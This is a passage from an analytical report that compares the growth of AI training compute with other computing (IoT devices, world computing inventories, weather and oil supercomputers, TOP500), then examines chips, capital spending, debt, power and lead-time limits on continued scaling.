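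Under a broad definition, there were about 50 billion connected devices in 2023, which matches the forecast number but came later than predicted. This total includes IoT Analytics' count of 16.6 billion devices, the 23.4 billion wired devices it excludes, and about 10 billion phones and computers. Under its narrower definition, IoT Analytics now expects the total to pass 50 billion by 2035.

Later forecasts were also wrong, though not always in the same direction. In 2018 IoT Analytics predicted 21.5 billion IoT devices for 2025, which was almost exactly right. After two years of fast growth, it raised the prediction to 30.9 billion, then cut it to 27.1 billion in 2021 and to about 21.4 billion by 2024. *IoT Connections Forecast* (2020), from GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, predicted 24.0 billion, which was closer than IoT Analytics' prediction that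 year.

IoT Analytics blamed its forecast cuts on the pandemic, chip shortages, inflation and weak demand in China. Each of these probably slowed growth, but the 2020 forecast also required growth of 21% a year for five years, and the number of devices was already growing more slowly than that when the forecast came out. Extrapolating the 30% annual growth of 2016 to 2019 would have been even less accurate, giving 47 billion devices in 2025. Berg Insight instead underestimated growth. In 2022 it forecast 4.3 billion devices on mobile networks by the end of 2026, but the number had nearly reached that by the end of 2025.

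### A forecast of devices and AI agents

The 2025 forecast by Refai-Ahmed and colleagues seems at first to support the claim. From 2026 to 2036, the number of AI agents rises about 81-fold, while the number of connected devices rises by only 63%. (They define agents broadly, to include chatbots, small cloud services and AI software built into devices.) The forecast has three steps, with t as the number of years after 2026:

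- devices = 25 billion × 1.05ᵗ
- agents per device = 2 × 50^(t/10)
- agents = devices × agents per device = 50 billion × 1.553ᵗ

The number of agents per device is forecast to rise from 2 to 100 in ten years, a factor of 50. Since the number of devices also rises 1.63-fold, the total number of agents grows about 81-fold, to about 4.1 trillion in 2036. Both grow exponentially in the forecast, agents at a constant 55% a year and devices at a constant 5%.

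It isn't evidence for that reading either, because Refai-Ahmed and colleagues assumed both curves instead of fitting them to data. For example, the factor of 50 comes from their choosing 2 and 100 as endpoints. They say they validated the model against industry figures for 2015 to 2023, but they don't report how well it fit. They also say changing growth rates by 1% could change the number of agents by up to 30%. In their formula, raising device growth from 5% to 6% changes the 2036 figure by 10%.

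The device forecast is also lower than a linear projection. At 5% a year, 25 billion devices grow by 1.25 billion in the first year and 1.9 billion in the tenth, so annual growth stays below the 2.2 billion that IoT Analytics has recorded since 2021 throughout the decade. Adding 2.2 billion a year to the same starting figure gives 47 billion devices in 2036, compared with 41 billion from the exponential forecast. Over a decade, the assumed growth rate can matter more than whether growth is linear or exponential.

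The paper's figures for internet traffic are harder to defend. Its review of earlier work gives 0.5 to 1 exabytes a day in 2026 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), rising to as much as 10 to 20 by 2036. Its own forecast starts at about 100 and reaches about 8,100. The starting points are at least a hundredfold apart, and the paper doesn't explain why. The higher one comes from assuming that each device uses 0.1 gigabytes a day and each agent 2 gigabytes. Agents then account for 98% of the traffic in 2026, so the traffic forecast is little more than the agent forecast multiplied by 2 gigabytes. Devices alone would use 2.5 exabytes a day, which is more than the lower estimate for all traffic that year.

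Refai-Ahmed and colleagues also offer two versions with a ceiling of 5 trillion agents. The logistic version starts from the same 50 billion agents, with r = 0.4, and reaches about 1.8 trillion in 2036, less than half the exponential figure. Much of that difference comes from slower growth from the start, since growth at r = 0.4 would reach only 2.7 trillion even without a ceiling. The logistic curve doesn't reach its midpoint until 2037, after the forecast ends. The exponential version would pass 5 trillion at about the same time.

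Their other bounded version uses a Gompertz curve, an S-curve that does most of its slowing after an early midpoint:

agents = K × exp(−exp(B − rt))

The paper sets B to ln(K/A₀), where K is the ceiling and A₀ is the number of agents in 2026. With a ceiling of 5 trillion, 100 times the starting number of 50 billion, the formula gives 5 trillion × e⁻¹⁰⁰ agents in 2026, which is far less than one. For the curve to start at 50 billion, B would have to be ln(ln(K/A₀)). If r is again 0.4, the printed formula gives 0.8 trillion agents in 2036. The corrected formula gives 4.6 trillion, which is more than the exponential gives, although the Gompertz curve was meant to show slower growth.

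## Does the contrast survive when all computing is measured in operations?

The AI figures count operations, while most of the others count objects such as transistors, servers and connected devices. A phone sold in 2026 counts as one device, just like a phone sold in 2016, even though it does far more arithmetic per second. Because machines become more powerful over time, to compare other computing with AI we need to multiply the number of machines by the operations each can perform.

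Suppose, for illustration, that the number of devices grows by 14% a year and the average device becomes 25% more powerful each year. Total capacity then grows by 42.5% a year (1.14 × 1.25 = 1.425). Someone who counted only the devices would see about a third of that growth.

Converting device counts to operations can also turn polynomial growth into nearly exponential growth. If the number of devices grows as tᵏ and the computing power of each grows as eʳᵗ, total capacity grows at a relative rate of k/t + r, which approaches r over time. For example, if the world keeps adding 2.2 billion connected devices a year to the 21.1 billion of 2025, growth in their number falls from 10% in 2026 to 5% in 2035. With the same hypothetical 25% annual improvement in each device, growth in total capacity falls only from 38% to 32%, and it can never fall below 25%. Capacity grows polynomially only if the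 number of devices and the computing power of each both grow polynomially.

For many connected devices, 25% is probably too high, since a water meter has little use for a faster chip.

The growth rate of AI compute also depends on the unit. From the chips that trained GPT-4 to those planned for Abilene, compute grows 3.55-fold a year in FLOP/s but only about 2.1-fold in number of chips.

### An inventory of the world's computers

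Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, tried to add up all the computing capacity on Earth. They estimated the number of machines of each type, multiplied it by the instructions per second that one such machine could carry out, and summed the results. (An instruction is one step of a program, similar to a FLOP but not the same.) Their general-purpose category covers personal computers, servers, supercomputers, games consoles, phones and pocket calculators. The combined capacity of these machines grew 58% a year from 1986 to 2007, when it reached 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, nearly 15,000 times the 1986 level.

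In a 2012 follow-up, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity*, Hilbert and López revised the rate to 61%. They also reported 86% annual growth in the capacity of special-purpose chips inside other machines, such as microcontrollers in cars and microwave ovens, signal processors in modems, and GPUs.

| Year | Instructions per second, all computers | Growth per year since the previous date |
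|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.3 × 10^14 | |
| 1993 | 2.25 × 10^16 | 63% |
| 2000 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 87% |
| 2007 | 1.96 × 10^20 | 95% |

The growth rate of these totals rose over time, so neither a power curve nor an exponential with a constant rate fits them. The rate rose because GPU capacity grew fastest and made up more and more of the total. General-purpose computers' share of the world's capacity fell from 41% in 1986 to 3% in 2007.

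This evidence has two weaknesses. The special-purpose total is incomplete because it includes only three kinds of chip. The figures also measure capacity, most of which sat idle. Hilbert and López estimate from the hours people spent at their machines that the world used 6% to 9% of its general-purpose capacity. Because that range is narrow, use must have grown at nearly the same rate as capacity, within about 2 percentage points a year.

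GPUs also make it harder to separate AI from other computing. They were the fastest-growing part of "other" computing in these data, and in 2007 they mostly drew graphics on screens. Today, chips descended from them train AI models.

### Board games, weather forecasts and oil wells

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) looks at individual uses of computers instead of the world total. It uses records of the computing power behind chess programs, Go programs, American weather forecasts and BP's search for oil. For each field, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of computing power, which amounts to fitting an exponential.

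| Field | Unit | Growth per year | R² | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Positions per second | 38% | 0.88 | 43 |
| Go | FLOP/s | 95% | 0.74 | 109 |
| Weather prediction | FLOP/s | 51% | 0.98 | 27 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | FLOP/s | 70% | 0.94 | 22 |

Chess and Go programs are themselves AI, so only the last two rows describe other computing. Thompson and colleagues also estimated growth of 145% a year for protein folding, but they had five observations, two of them from DeepMind's AI systems, and the standard error is larger than the estimated slope.

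The weather series is the most informative. It covers the computers of the US weather agency, NOAA, from 1956 to 2017. At the fitted rate, they became about 10^11 times as powerful, or 36 doublings, and the actual figures typically differ from the fitted line by a factor of 2.5. A tenth-degree power curve with the same endpoints would be more than 600 times too high halfway through the period, and the 27 observations are more than enough to rule it out.

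They are too few to rule out a recent slowdown, however. If NOAA's growth had dropped to 35% a year in the last decade of the record, the final figure would be only about three times below the line, not much more than the usual scatter. (Thompson and colleagues give the growth rate as 48% in their text and 51% in their table, which makes little difference here.)

The oil series covers one company for about two decades. The standard error of its slope implies growth of roughly 62% to 78% a year, but the true uncertainty is larger because a company keeps the same supercomputer for several years, so the observations aren't independent. Computing power grew at similar rates at two other companies, by 83% a year at ExxonMobil from 1998 to 2019 and 63% a year at Chevron from 1991 to 2012, based on the start and end figures that Thompson and colleagues report.

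Thompson and colleagues also suggest why these users kept buying so much more computing. Each tenfold increase in NOAA's computing power was associated with a drop of about a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of its three-day temperature forecasts. To improve forecasts by the same amount every decade, the agency has to multiply its computing power by the same factor every decade, which is exponential growth.

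Doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. The European forecasting centre cut the width of its grid squares from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 in 2016, which by that rule takes about 13,000 times as much. Forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how far the results diverge, which can multiply the work by another 50 to 100. Together these changes would require computing to grow by about 45% a year, close to the growth in NOAA's computing power.

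Chess shows that such demand can fade. The cost of the hardware behind the best programs peaked when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, and has fallen since. Once a program could beat every human player, people had less reason to pay for a bigger machine. Weather forecasting has no equivalent finishing point, though an agency's budget may limit how much computing it buys.

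### A century of records

Growth also speeds up in much longer series. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) covers record performance in storing, transmitting and processing information. It uses two series for each task, performance and performance per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century, when mechanical calculators did the processing.

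Their method tests polynomial against exponential growth directly. They fitted the curve

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where α and β set its level and pace and λ sets its shape. If λ is positive, the curve is a polynomial of degree 1/λ. As λ approaches zero it becomes an exponential, and if λ is negative it is a hyperbola. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant margin, even though Nagy and colleagues allowed for errors that persist from one year to the next. Doubling times had been getting shorter.

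They couldn't establish which faster-than-exponential curve was right. An exponential whose rate changes once had a better BIC score than the hyperbola in five of six cases, but the differences were too small to be decisive. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, so even one that fits the past must eventually fail.

*What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for computing, describes the acceleration as three successive periods of exponential growth. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that.

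*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that record performance in a whole field of technology improves at a constant exponential rate over the long run, and that S-curves describe only short stretches. Its evidence includes work by Koh and Magee, who compiled data series and fitted constant rates to them. Nagy and colleagues reanalysed the same series, so the same data support either exponential or faster growth, depending on the statistical method. Neither analysis finds polynomial growth.

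These records show the best machine or the best value for money, though, not how many machines people bought. The data come from a 2006 compilation, so they stop at about the time Dennard scaling broke down.

### How S-curves add up

The usual explanation for a century of exponential growth is a chain of S-curves, like the waves in Intel's chips. Computers went from mechanical parts to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits.

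A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each new technology improves on the last by a similar factor. Suppose each technology lasts ten years. If each one multiplies performance by ten, the long-run trend is exponential, at 26% a year, but if each one adds the same amount of performance as the one before, the trend is linear.

Growth in computing also has to happen at several levels at once. Faster chips are little use in a computer with slow memory, and faster computers are little use without programs that can use the extra speed. The number of buyers has to grow too, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. At constant prices, the market must double as well to pay for the next factory. The market for any one product eventually stops growing, but the industry has kept growing by finding new markets, such as personal computers, then phones, and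 now AI data centres.

This account explains how exponential growth can outlast any one technology, but it does not guarantee that the next technology or market will arrive in time to sustain that growth.

### Has growth outside AI slowed?

The inventory of world capacity ends in 2007, and the weather and oil series all end by 2020. Growth outside AI may well have slowed since, and there is good evidence that part of it did. According to *Sustainable Computing*, the number of operations that computers at full load perform per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years for decades (56% growth a year), but only every 2.6 years after 2000 (31%). Average efficiency, which includes time spent idle, kept doubling about every 1.5 years because machines were busier and wasted less power while idle. That source of improvement is limited, since machines can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

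The work done in data centres also grew more slowly than Hilbert and López's total, at about 25% a year from 2010 to 2018, although that figure is based on the number of applications running instead of the number of operations.

A slowdown of this size would fit a polynomial, but only one of high degree. Suppose general-purpose capacity had followed a power curve since 1971, when Intel released its first microprocessor. To grow an average of 58% a year from 1986 to 2007, the curve would need a degree of 11, and it would then have grown 29% a year from 2010 to 2018. The available data don't rule out such a curve, but it is far steeper than the linear or quadratic growth that would make the contrast with AI interesting.

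TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. In its *June 2026* (2026) list, a new Chinese machine, LineShine, came first with 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It replaced El Capitan, an American machine that had led since November 2024. GIXtools' *El Capitan retains No. 1 supercomputer ranking* gives El Capitan's speed as 1.742 exaflop/s. LineShine was still first in November 2026 with the same score, so the record rose by 26% in two years, or 12% a year. For comparison, the fastest computers sped up about a trillionfold between 1965 and 2015, or 74% a year.

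Records rise in steps, so two years of data are weak evidence, but the small number of new systems also suggests a slowdown. *TOP500新增28套超算*, a Chinese article on the results, reports that only 28 new systems joined the list in November 2026. At that pace, replacing all 500 would take nine years. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, reports that this was the fewest in 33 years and links it to AI data centres taking up the new hardware. If that is right, the slowdown is partly a side effect of the AI boom.

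The list also misses some machines. China's entries fell from 63 to 46 in June 2025, and TOP500 noted that China had again entered no new systems. By November 2026 it had 18, compared with 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *全球超算500强新榜单发布 中国超算蝉联榜首* (2026). China still builds very fast supercomputers, such as LineShine, so its entries probably fell more because it reports fewer machines than because it owns fewer.

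Data traffic has grown more slowly than computing, but perhaps more steadily. Hilbert and López found that two-way telecommunication grew 28% a year from 1986 to 2007. Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, note that this is close to the 26% a year that Cisco projected for internet traffic from 2017 to 2022. If a power curve started with the ARPANET in 1969 and matched the earlier rate, its growth would have slowed to 14% a year by the later period. If it started with the first telephones in 1876, its growth would have slowed only to 23%, but it would need a degree of about 30. The comparison favours an exponential, but only weakly, because the later figure is a forecast and the two studies define traffic differently.

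Shorter records make it much harder to distinguish exponential growth from growth that levels off. *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data* (Makarenko, 2011) fitted two curves to the world's annual production of digital data from 2006 to 2012. An exponential had a correlation of 0.9997 with the seven figures, and a logistic curve had one of 0.9999. Makarenko preferred the logistic, partly because an exponential would eventually require more bits than there are particles in the universe, and concluded that production would level off at 13.2 zettabytes a year (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes).

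A polynomial also fits these seven figures well. A sixth-degree power curve starting in 1995 comes within 4% of each one, while Makarenko's exponential is 20% too high in 2006. For 2020, the logistic predicts 12 zettabytes, the power curve 25 and the exponential 64. The argument about particles concerns the year 2342, so it doesn't help to choose between the three curves.

### One extreme project against everyone's total

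A frontier training run is a single project by one company, while a count of servers or connected devices includes everyone's. While the largest project is a small share of the total, it can grow much faster than the total for years by taking a bigger share. In 2011, Hilbert and López estimated that IBM's Watson, which had just won *Jeopardy!*, had about 0.001% of the world's general-purpose computing capacity.

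Training runs still use a small share of AI computing capacity. Training Grok 4 took about 0.1% of the operations that all the AI chips in service at the end of 2025 could perform in a year at full speed. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year and total capacity 3.3-fold, that share will rise about 1.5-fold a year and reach 100% in about 17 years. Until then, estimating the growth of AI computing as a whole from the growth of the largest run would give too high a figure.

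A fair comparison sets one extreme against another, or one total against another.

| Comparison | AI | Other computing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the largest facility | 3.3-fold a year since August 2024 | 1.12-fold a year, November 2024 to November 2026 (TOP500) |
| Capacity of one large user | 4.1-fold a year, 2023 to 2025 (OpenAI) | 1.5-fold at NOAA, 1956 to 2017; 1.7-fold at BP, 1999 to 2020 (Thompson and colleagues) |
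| World capacity | 3.3-fold a year, 2022 to 2025 | 1.6-fold a year, 1986 to 2007 (Hilbert and López) |

AI has grown faster in every row, so the difference in rates doesn't come only from the choice of units. But it is smaller than a comparison of training compute with device counts suggests. Little evidence remains that AI compute grows exponentially while other computing grows polynomially, because the long series for other computing also grew roughly exponentially or faster.

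Only the first row compares figures from the same years, and even those use different arithmetic. Colossus 2 can perform about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, almost 700 times LineShine's score in 64-bit arithmetic. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) reports that El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflop/s in a test that allows lower precision, nine times its 64-bit score. The Colossus 2 figure is about 90 times that, and the gap would be smaller in practice because the Colossus figure assumes that every chip runs at full speed.

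The third row has a gap of 15 years between its two columns. Hilbert's later updates cover storage and telecommunication but not computing, so the world's general-purpose computing capacity today is largely a guess. If it had kept growing 58% a year after 2007, it would have reached 2.4 × 10^22 instructions per second by the end of 2025, more than the 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s of all the AI chips running then. If growth had dropped to 25% a year, it would have reached 3.6 × 10^20, about 2% of the AI figure.

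Forecasts of total computing power can't replace an inventory. Lingam and colleagues cite a forecast by the Chinese company Huawei that the world's computing power, including AI, will reach about 10^23 FLOP/s in 2030. But AI chips alone would pass that level around the end of 2027 if their capacity grew 2.5-fold a year. A better test would repeat Hilbert and López's count for every year since 2007, counting AI chips separately and measuring all speeds at the same numerical precision.

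## Why has AI compute outgrown the chips it runs on, and can that continue?

A company can raise a model's training compute without waiting for better chips, by buying more of them or running them for longer. The total is the product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × running time × share of capacity used

Colossus, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and a top speed of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Training uses less than the top speed when some chips are busy with other work or waiting for data. At 40% of top speed, ninety days of training would come to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

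### Where fivefold growth comes from

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each system used AI chips and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the speed of the leading system. To measure growth, they used the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. About half of that growth came from more chips and half from faster ones.

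Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the other two factors must supply the rest.

| Factor | Annual growth factor | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| FLOP/s per chip | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Length of training runs | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Share of capacity used, to reach 4 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Share of capacity used, to reach 5 | 1.4 | 5 |

Nobody has measured the share directly, and it may not have grown that much. The speed of company-owned systems grew 3.0-fold a year, faster than that of other systems, if each system's speed is taken at the lowest precision it supports. Training runs also got longer, which raises the growth in compute per run to 4.2-fold a year, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for frontier training compute between 2018 and 2024. Pilz and colleagues also estimated that the system speed needed for the largest runs grew 3.4-fold a year, but the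 difference from 3.0 is not statistically significant.

They found that the fastest company systems consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed, which suggests that companies had a lot of room to devote larger shares of these systems to a single run. Some companies have probably used up that room. At 40% of full speed, Grok 4's training would have occupied all of Colossus for 72 days, or a tenth of it for about two years.

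The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. The trend also excludes several very large systems from 2017 and 2018. Including them would have made growth look slower.

Lengthening training runs can't add to compute growth for much longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. It expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would drop to 3.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer runs. That seems too high, since a 1.4-fold increase in run length accounts for only about a fifth of 4.8-fold growth on a logarithmic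 scale. Developers could compensate by spreading a run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

### Money explains most of the gap over transistors

Transistors per chip have grown about 1.41-fold a year, while the speed of the chips in leading AI supercomputers has grown 1.6-fold. Better circuits for AI arithmetic therefore add only about 13% a year to the gain from extra transistors. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and the rest of that growth comes from using more chips, for longer, with less of their capacity going to other work. On a logarithmic scale, these changes account for about 90% of the gap between the growth rates of training compute and transistor counts.

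Companies have to pay for nearly all of this growth. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of leading systems grew 1.9-fold a year and their power needs 2.0-fold. Colossus cost about $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts, while the leading system of 2019, the US government's Summit, cost about $200 million and drew 13 megawatts. Since speed grew 2.5-fold a year, the speed each dollar bought grew only about 1.3-fold a year.

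Governments and universities can buy the same chips as companies, so they offer a rough comparison. The performance of their leading AI systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of companies' leading systems grew 2.7-fold, both measured in 16-bit arithmetic. Bigger budgets can explain this difference, but better technology can't. Companies' share of the capacity in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

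### How long can spending outgrow revenue?

The four companies that build most of the world's large data centres had over $210 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026).

| Company | 2026 forecast made in January | 2026 forecast made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175 to 185 billion | $195 to 205 billion |
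| Meta | $115 to 135 billion | $135 to 145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| **Total** | **$640 billion or more** | **$720 to 740 billion** |

The companies had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so these forecasts imply a fourth quarter much like the third. Other totals are higher because they include more items. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate of about $800 billion that includes finance leases and customers' prepayments.

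Fitzgerald also notes that the four companies spent 84% as much in the third quarter alone as in all of 2024, so their 2024 total was about $250 billion. Their spending has therefore grown about 1.7-fold a year. A dollar has lately bought about 1.49 times as much AI computing each year as the year before. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year, as one would expect from these two rates combined (1.7 × 1.49).

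Suppose the four companies take in roughly $2 trillion in 2026 and their revenue grows 15% a year. Capital spending of $730 billion is then 37% of revenue. If it kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would reach 54% of revenue in 2027, 80% in 2028 and 118% in 2029. Spending could therefore outgrow revenue at this pace for two more years at most, and only if shareholders and lenders accepted that just a fifth of revenue was left for wages, electricity and profit. If spending then grew only as fast as revenue, new AI computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

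Investors are already uneasy. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that growth in advertising and online shopping, which pay for much of this construction, slowed in the third quarter. It also reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value after publishing its results. Microsoft's cloud business was an exception, with revenue up 48%.

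Revenue from AI itself is growing much faster than 15% a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Revenue for the whole generative AI industry was approaching $200 billion a year. If the industry's revenue tripled every year while the four companies' capital spending grew 1.7-fold, it would overtake that spending in a little over two years. If it only doubled every year, overtaking the spending would take eight years. The case for continued spending therefore depends heavily on a growth rate that nobody can predict well. That rate may already be falling, since OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

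AI revenue can't keep tripling indefinitely. At this rate it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, according to You and Bye, who don't consider that a reasonable forecast.

### Borrowing against future revenue

Companies can also spend money they haven't earned yet. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing data centres and chips for Anthropic, whose annual revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the project. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A separate company, not Anthropic, borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.

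Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest protected part pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion is unprotected and pays 8.5%, so lenders see a serious risk that Anthropic won't pay, but will take it for an extra 2.75 percentage points. Because of loans like these, Epoch AI doesn't expect money to be the immediate obstacle.

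That seems right for 2027, but the evidence is weaker for later years. Google gives a similar guarantee for the data-centre loans, so lenders are partly relying on Google's credit. Google's parent, however, is spending more than its operations bring in. A guarantee costs nothing until a customer defaults, but many customers might default at once if AI revenue were lower than expected.

Some people in the business think money is already the main constraint. The Information argues this in its introduction to a panel of executives from cloud companies that rent out AI chips. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and puts the investment needed by 2030 at about $7 trillion. That would average roughly $1.75 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, or 2.4 times what the four largest spenders plan for 2026. *Slowdown After 2028* also projects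 that, unless AI has transformative commercial success, funding will run short by about 2029 and training compute will then grow three to four times more slowly. The same slowdown would reduce the 3.55-fold annual hardware growth it describes to about 1.4- to 1.5-fold.

### Electricity

Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any industrial site uses today. Epoch AI and EPRI, the power industry's research institute, estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

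The United States could generate that much power, but connecting it to one site can take years. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) report waits of more than five years for a grid connection in some regions and four to seven years for new gas turbines. Transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers often have backlogs of several years.

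Newkirk and colleagues then modelled four ways to power an AI data centre across the continental United States: a grid connection, on-site gas turbines, and two designs that combine solar panels with batteries. Solar power with batteries is rarely the cheapest per kilowatt-hour, but a data centre loses valuable computing time while it waits for power. With that loss included, one of the solar designs was the cheapest option in 85% of locations, or in 55% if gas turbines arrived faster.

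So electricity may raise costs and delay projects without setting a hard limit. The chip analyst Dylan Patel is more optimistic in a talk summarised in *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, and expects the United States to add 20 gigawatts a year without much trouble. That would be enough for now, since the four companies' 2026 spending would pay for about 15 gigawatts at $50 billion each. But Patel counts on gas plants for some of the new power, which is hard to reconcile with turbine waits of four years or more.

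### Packaging and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply it with data. A manufacturing step called advanced packaging mounts them side by side on a base with very fine wiring. A shortage of either memory or packaging limits how many chips can be finished, even if factories can make enough processors.

Every such chip goes through packaging, so packaging capacity must have grown at least as fast as the number of chips sold. Shipments of Google's chips rose 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to about 800,000 according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. This suggests that packaging was not a rigid limit on them, though one supplier may have gained capacity that another lost.

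Memory supply looks tighter. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* reports the view of one analyst, Patel, that memory and processors will limit AI more than power will by 2030. The recent tenfold rise in memory prices fits his judgement. A memory shortage would also slow growth in computing outside AI, because phones and ordinary servers use memory chips from the same few manufacturers.

### Forecasts of a slowdown, and how they have fared

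In 2021 Lohn and Musser worked out what would happen if training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, as OpenAI had measured. At Google's cloud prices, training GPT-3 cost at least $1.65 million. If the trend continued, a single training run would cost a larger share of US GDP by October 2024 than the Apollo programme did in its peak year, and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. Even if computing per dollar doubled every two years, the June 2026 date would move only to May 2027. By the end of 2025, training one model would also require every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years.

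They were right that this trend had to break, though compute still grew about fivefold a year. They also doubted that developers could coordinate many more chips than the 4,480 used to train the largest language model of the time, but less than four years later Colossus had 200,000 chips.

As an extreme case, they estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 chips for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they thought a nation-state could afford. At the chip speed they assumed, that is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4, which a private company trained in 2025.

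Their reasoning also applies at the slower rate, but the dates are later. Starting from the same $1.65 million and growing fivefold a year, the cost of a training run would pass $30 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy, in late 2030. If computing per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year, the cost would reach that level two years later. Fivefold annual growth therefore can't last far into the 2030s unless computing becomes much cheaper or the economy much larger.

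Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined four limits: electricity, chip manufacturing, the supply of training data and the "latency wall", a limit on speed because each training step has to wait for the one before, however many chips are used. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. The supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues project for 2030, with a top speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, would perform about that many operations in nine months at 40% of its top speed.

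Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* repeated the conclusion in September 2025 and extended it to inference, investment and energy. It named investor sentiment, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. But the largest publicly known training run has hardly grown since early 2025. To rise from 5 × 10^26 FLOP now to 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, it would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year, faster than the fourfold pace the forecast originally assumed.

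### Longer lead times

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that growth in AI compute will slow because bigger projects take longer to finish, and investors will want to see a return on one project before they pay for another ten times larger.

| What a developer has to do | Total investment in compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
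| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to 30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. The size of the effect is uncertain, and Epoch AI's article gives eight months per tenfold increase in one place and a year in another. The Colossus data center took only 122 days to build, compared with the typical one to two years.

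Investors have been less cautious than this argument assumes. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, and lenders committed much of the money for Anthropic's chips before its revenue took off. Epoch AI contrasts real investors with its own economic model, *GATE* (2025), which implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. *GATE* calculates the best plan for society as a whole, and its basic version assumes the planner knows how AI will develop. Real investment is far below $25 trillion but well above the pace in the lead-time forecast.

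Construction delays have been easier to find. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of short updates, reports that no data centre will be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expects the size of the largest data centre to return to its trend soon afterwards, which would make this a temporary slowdown.

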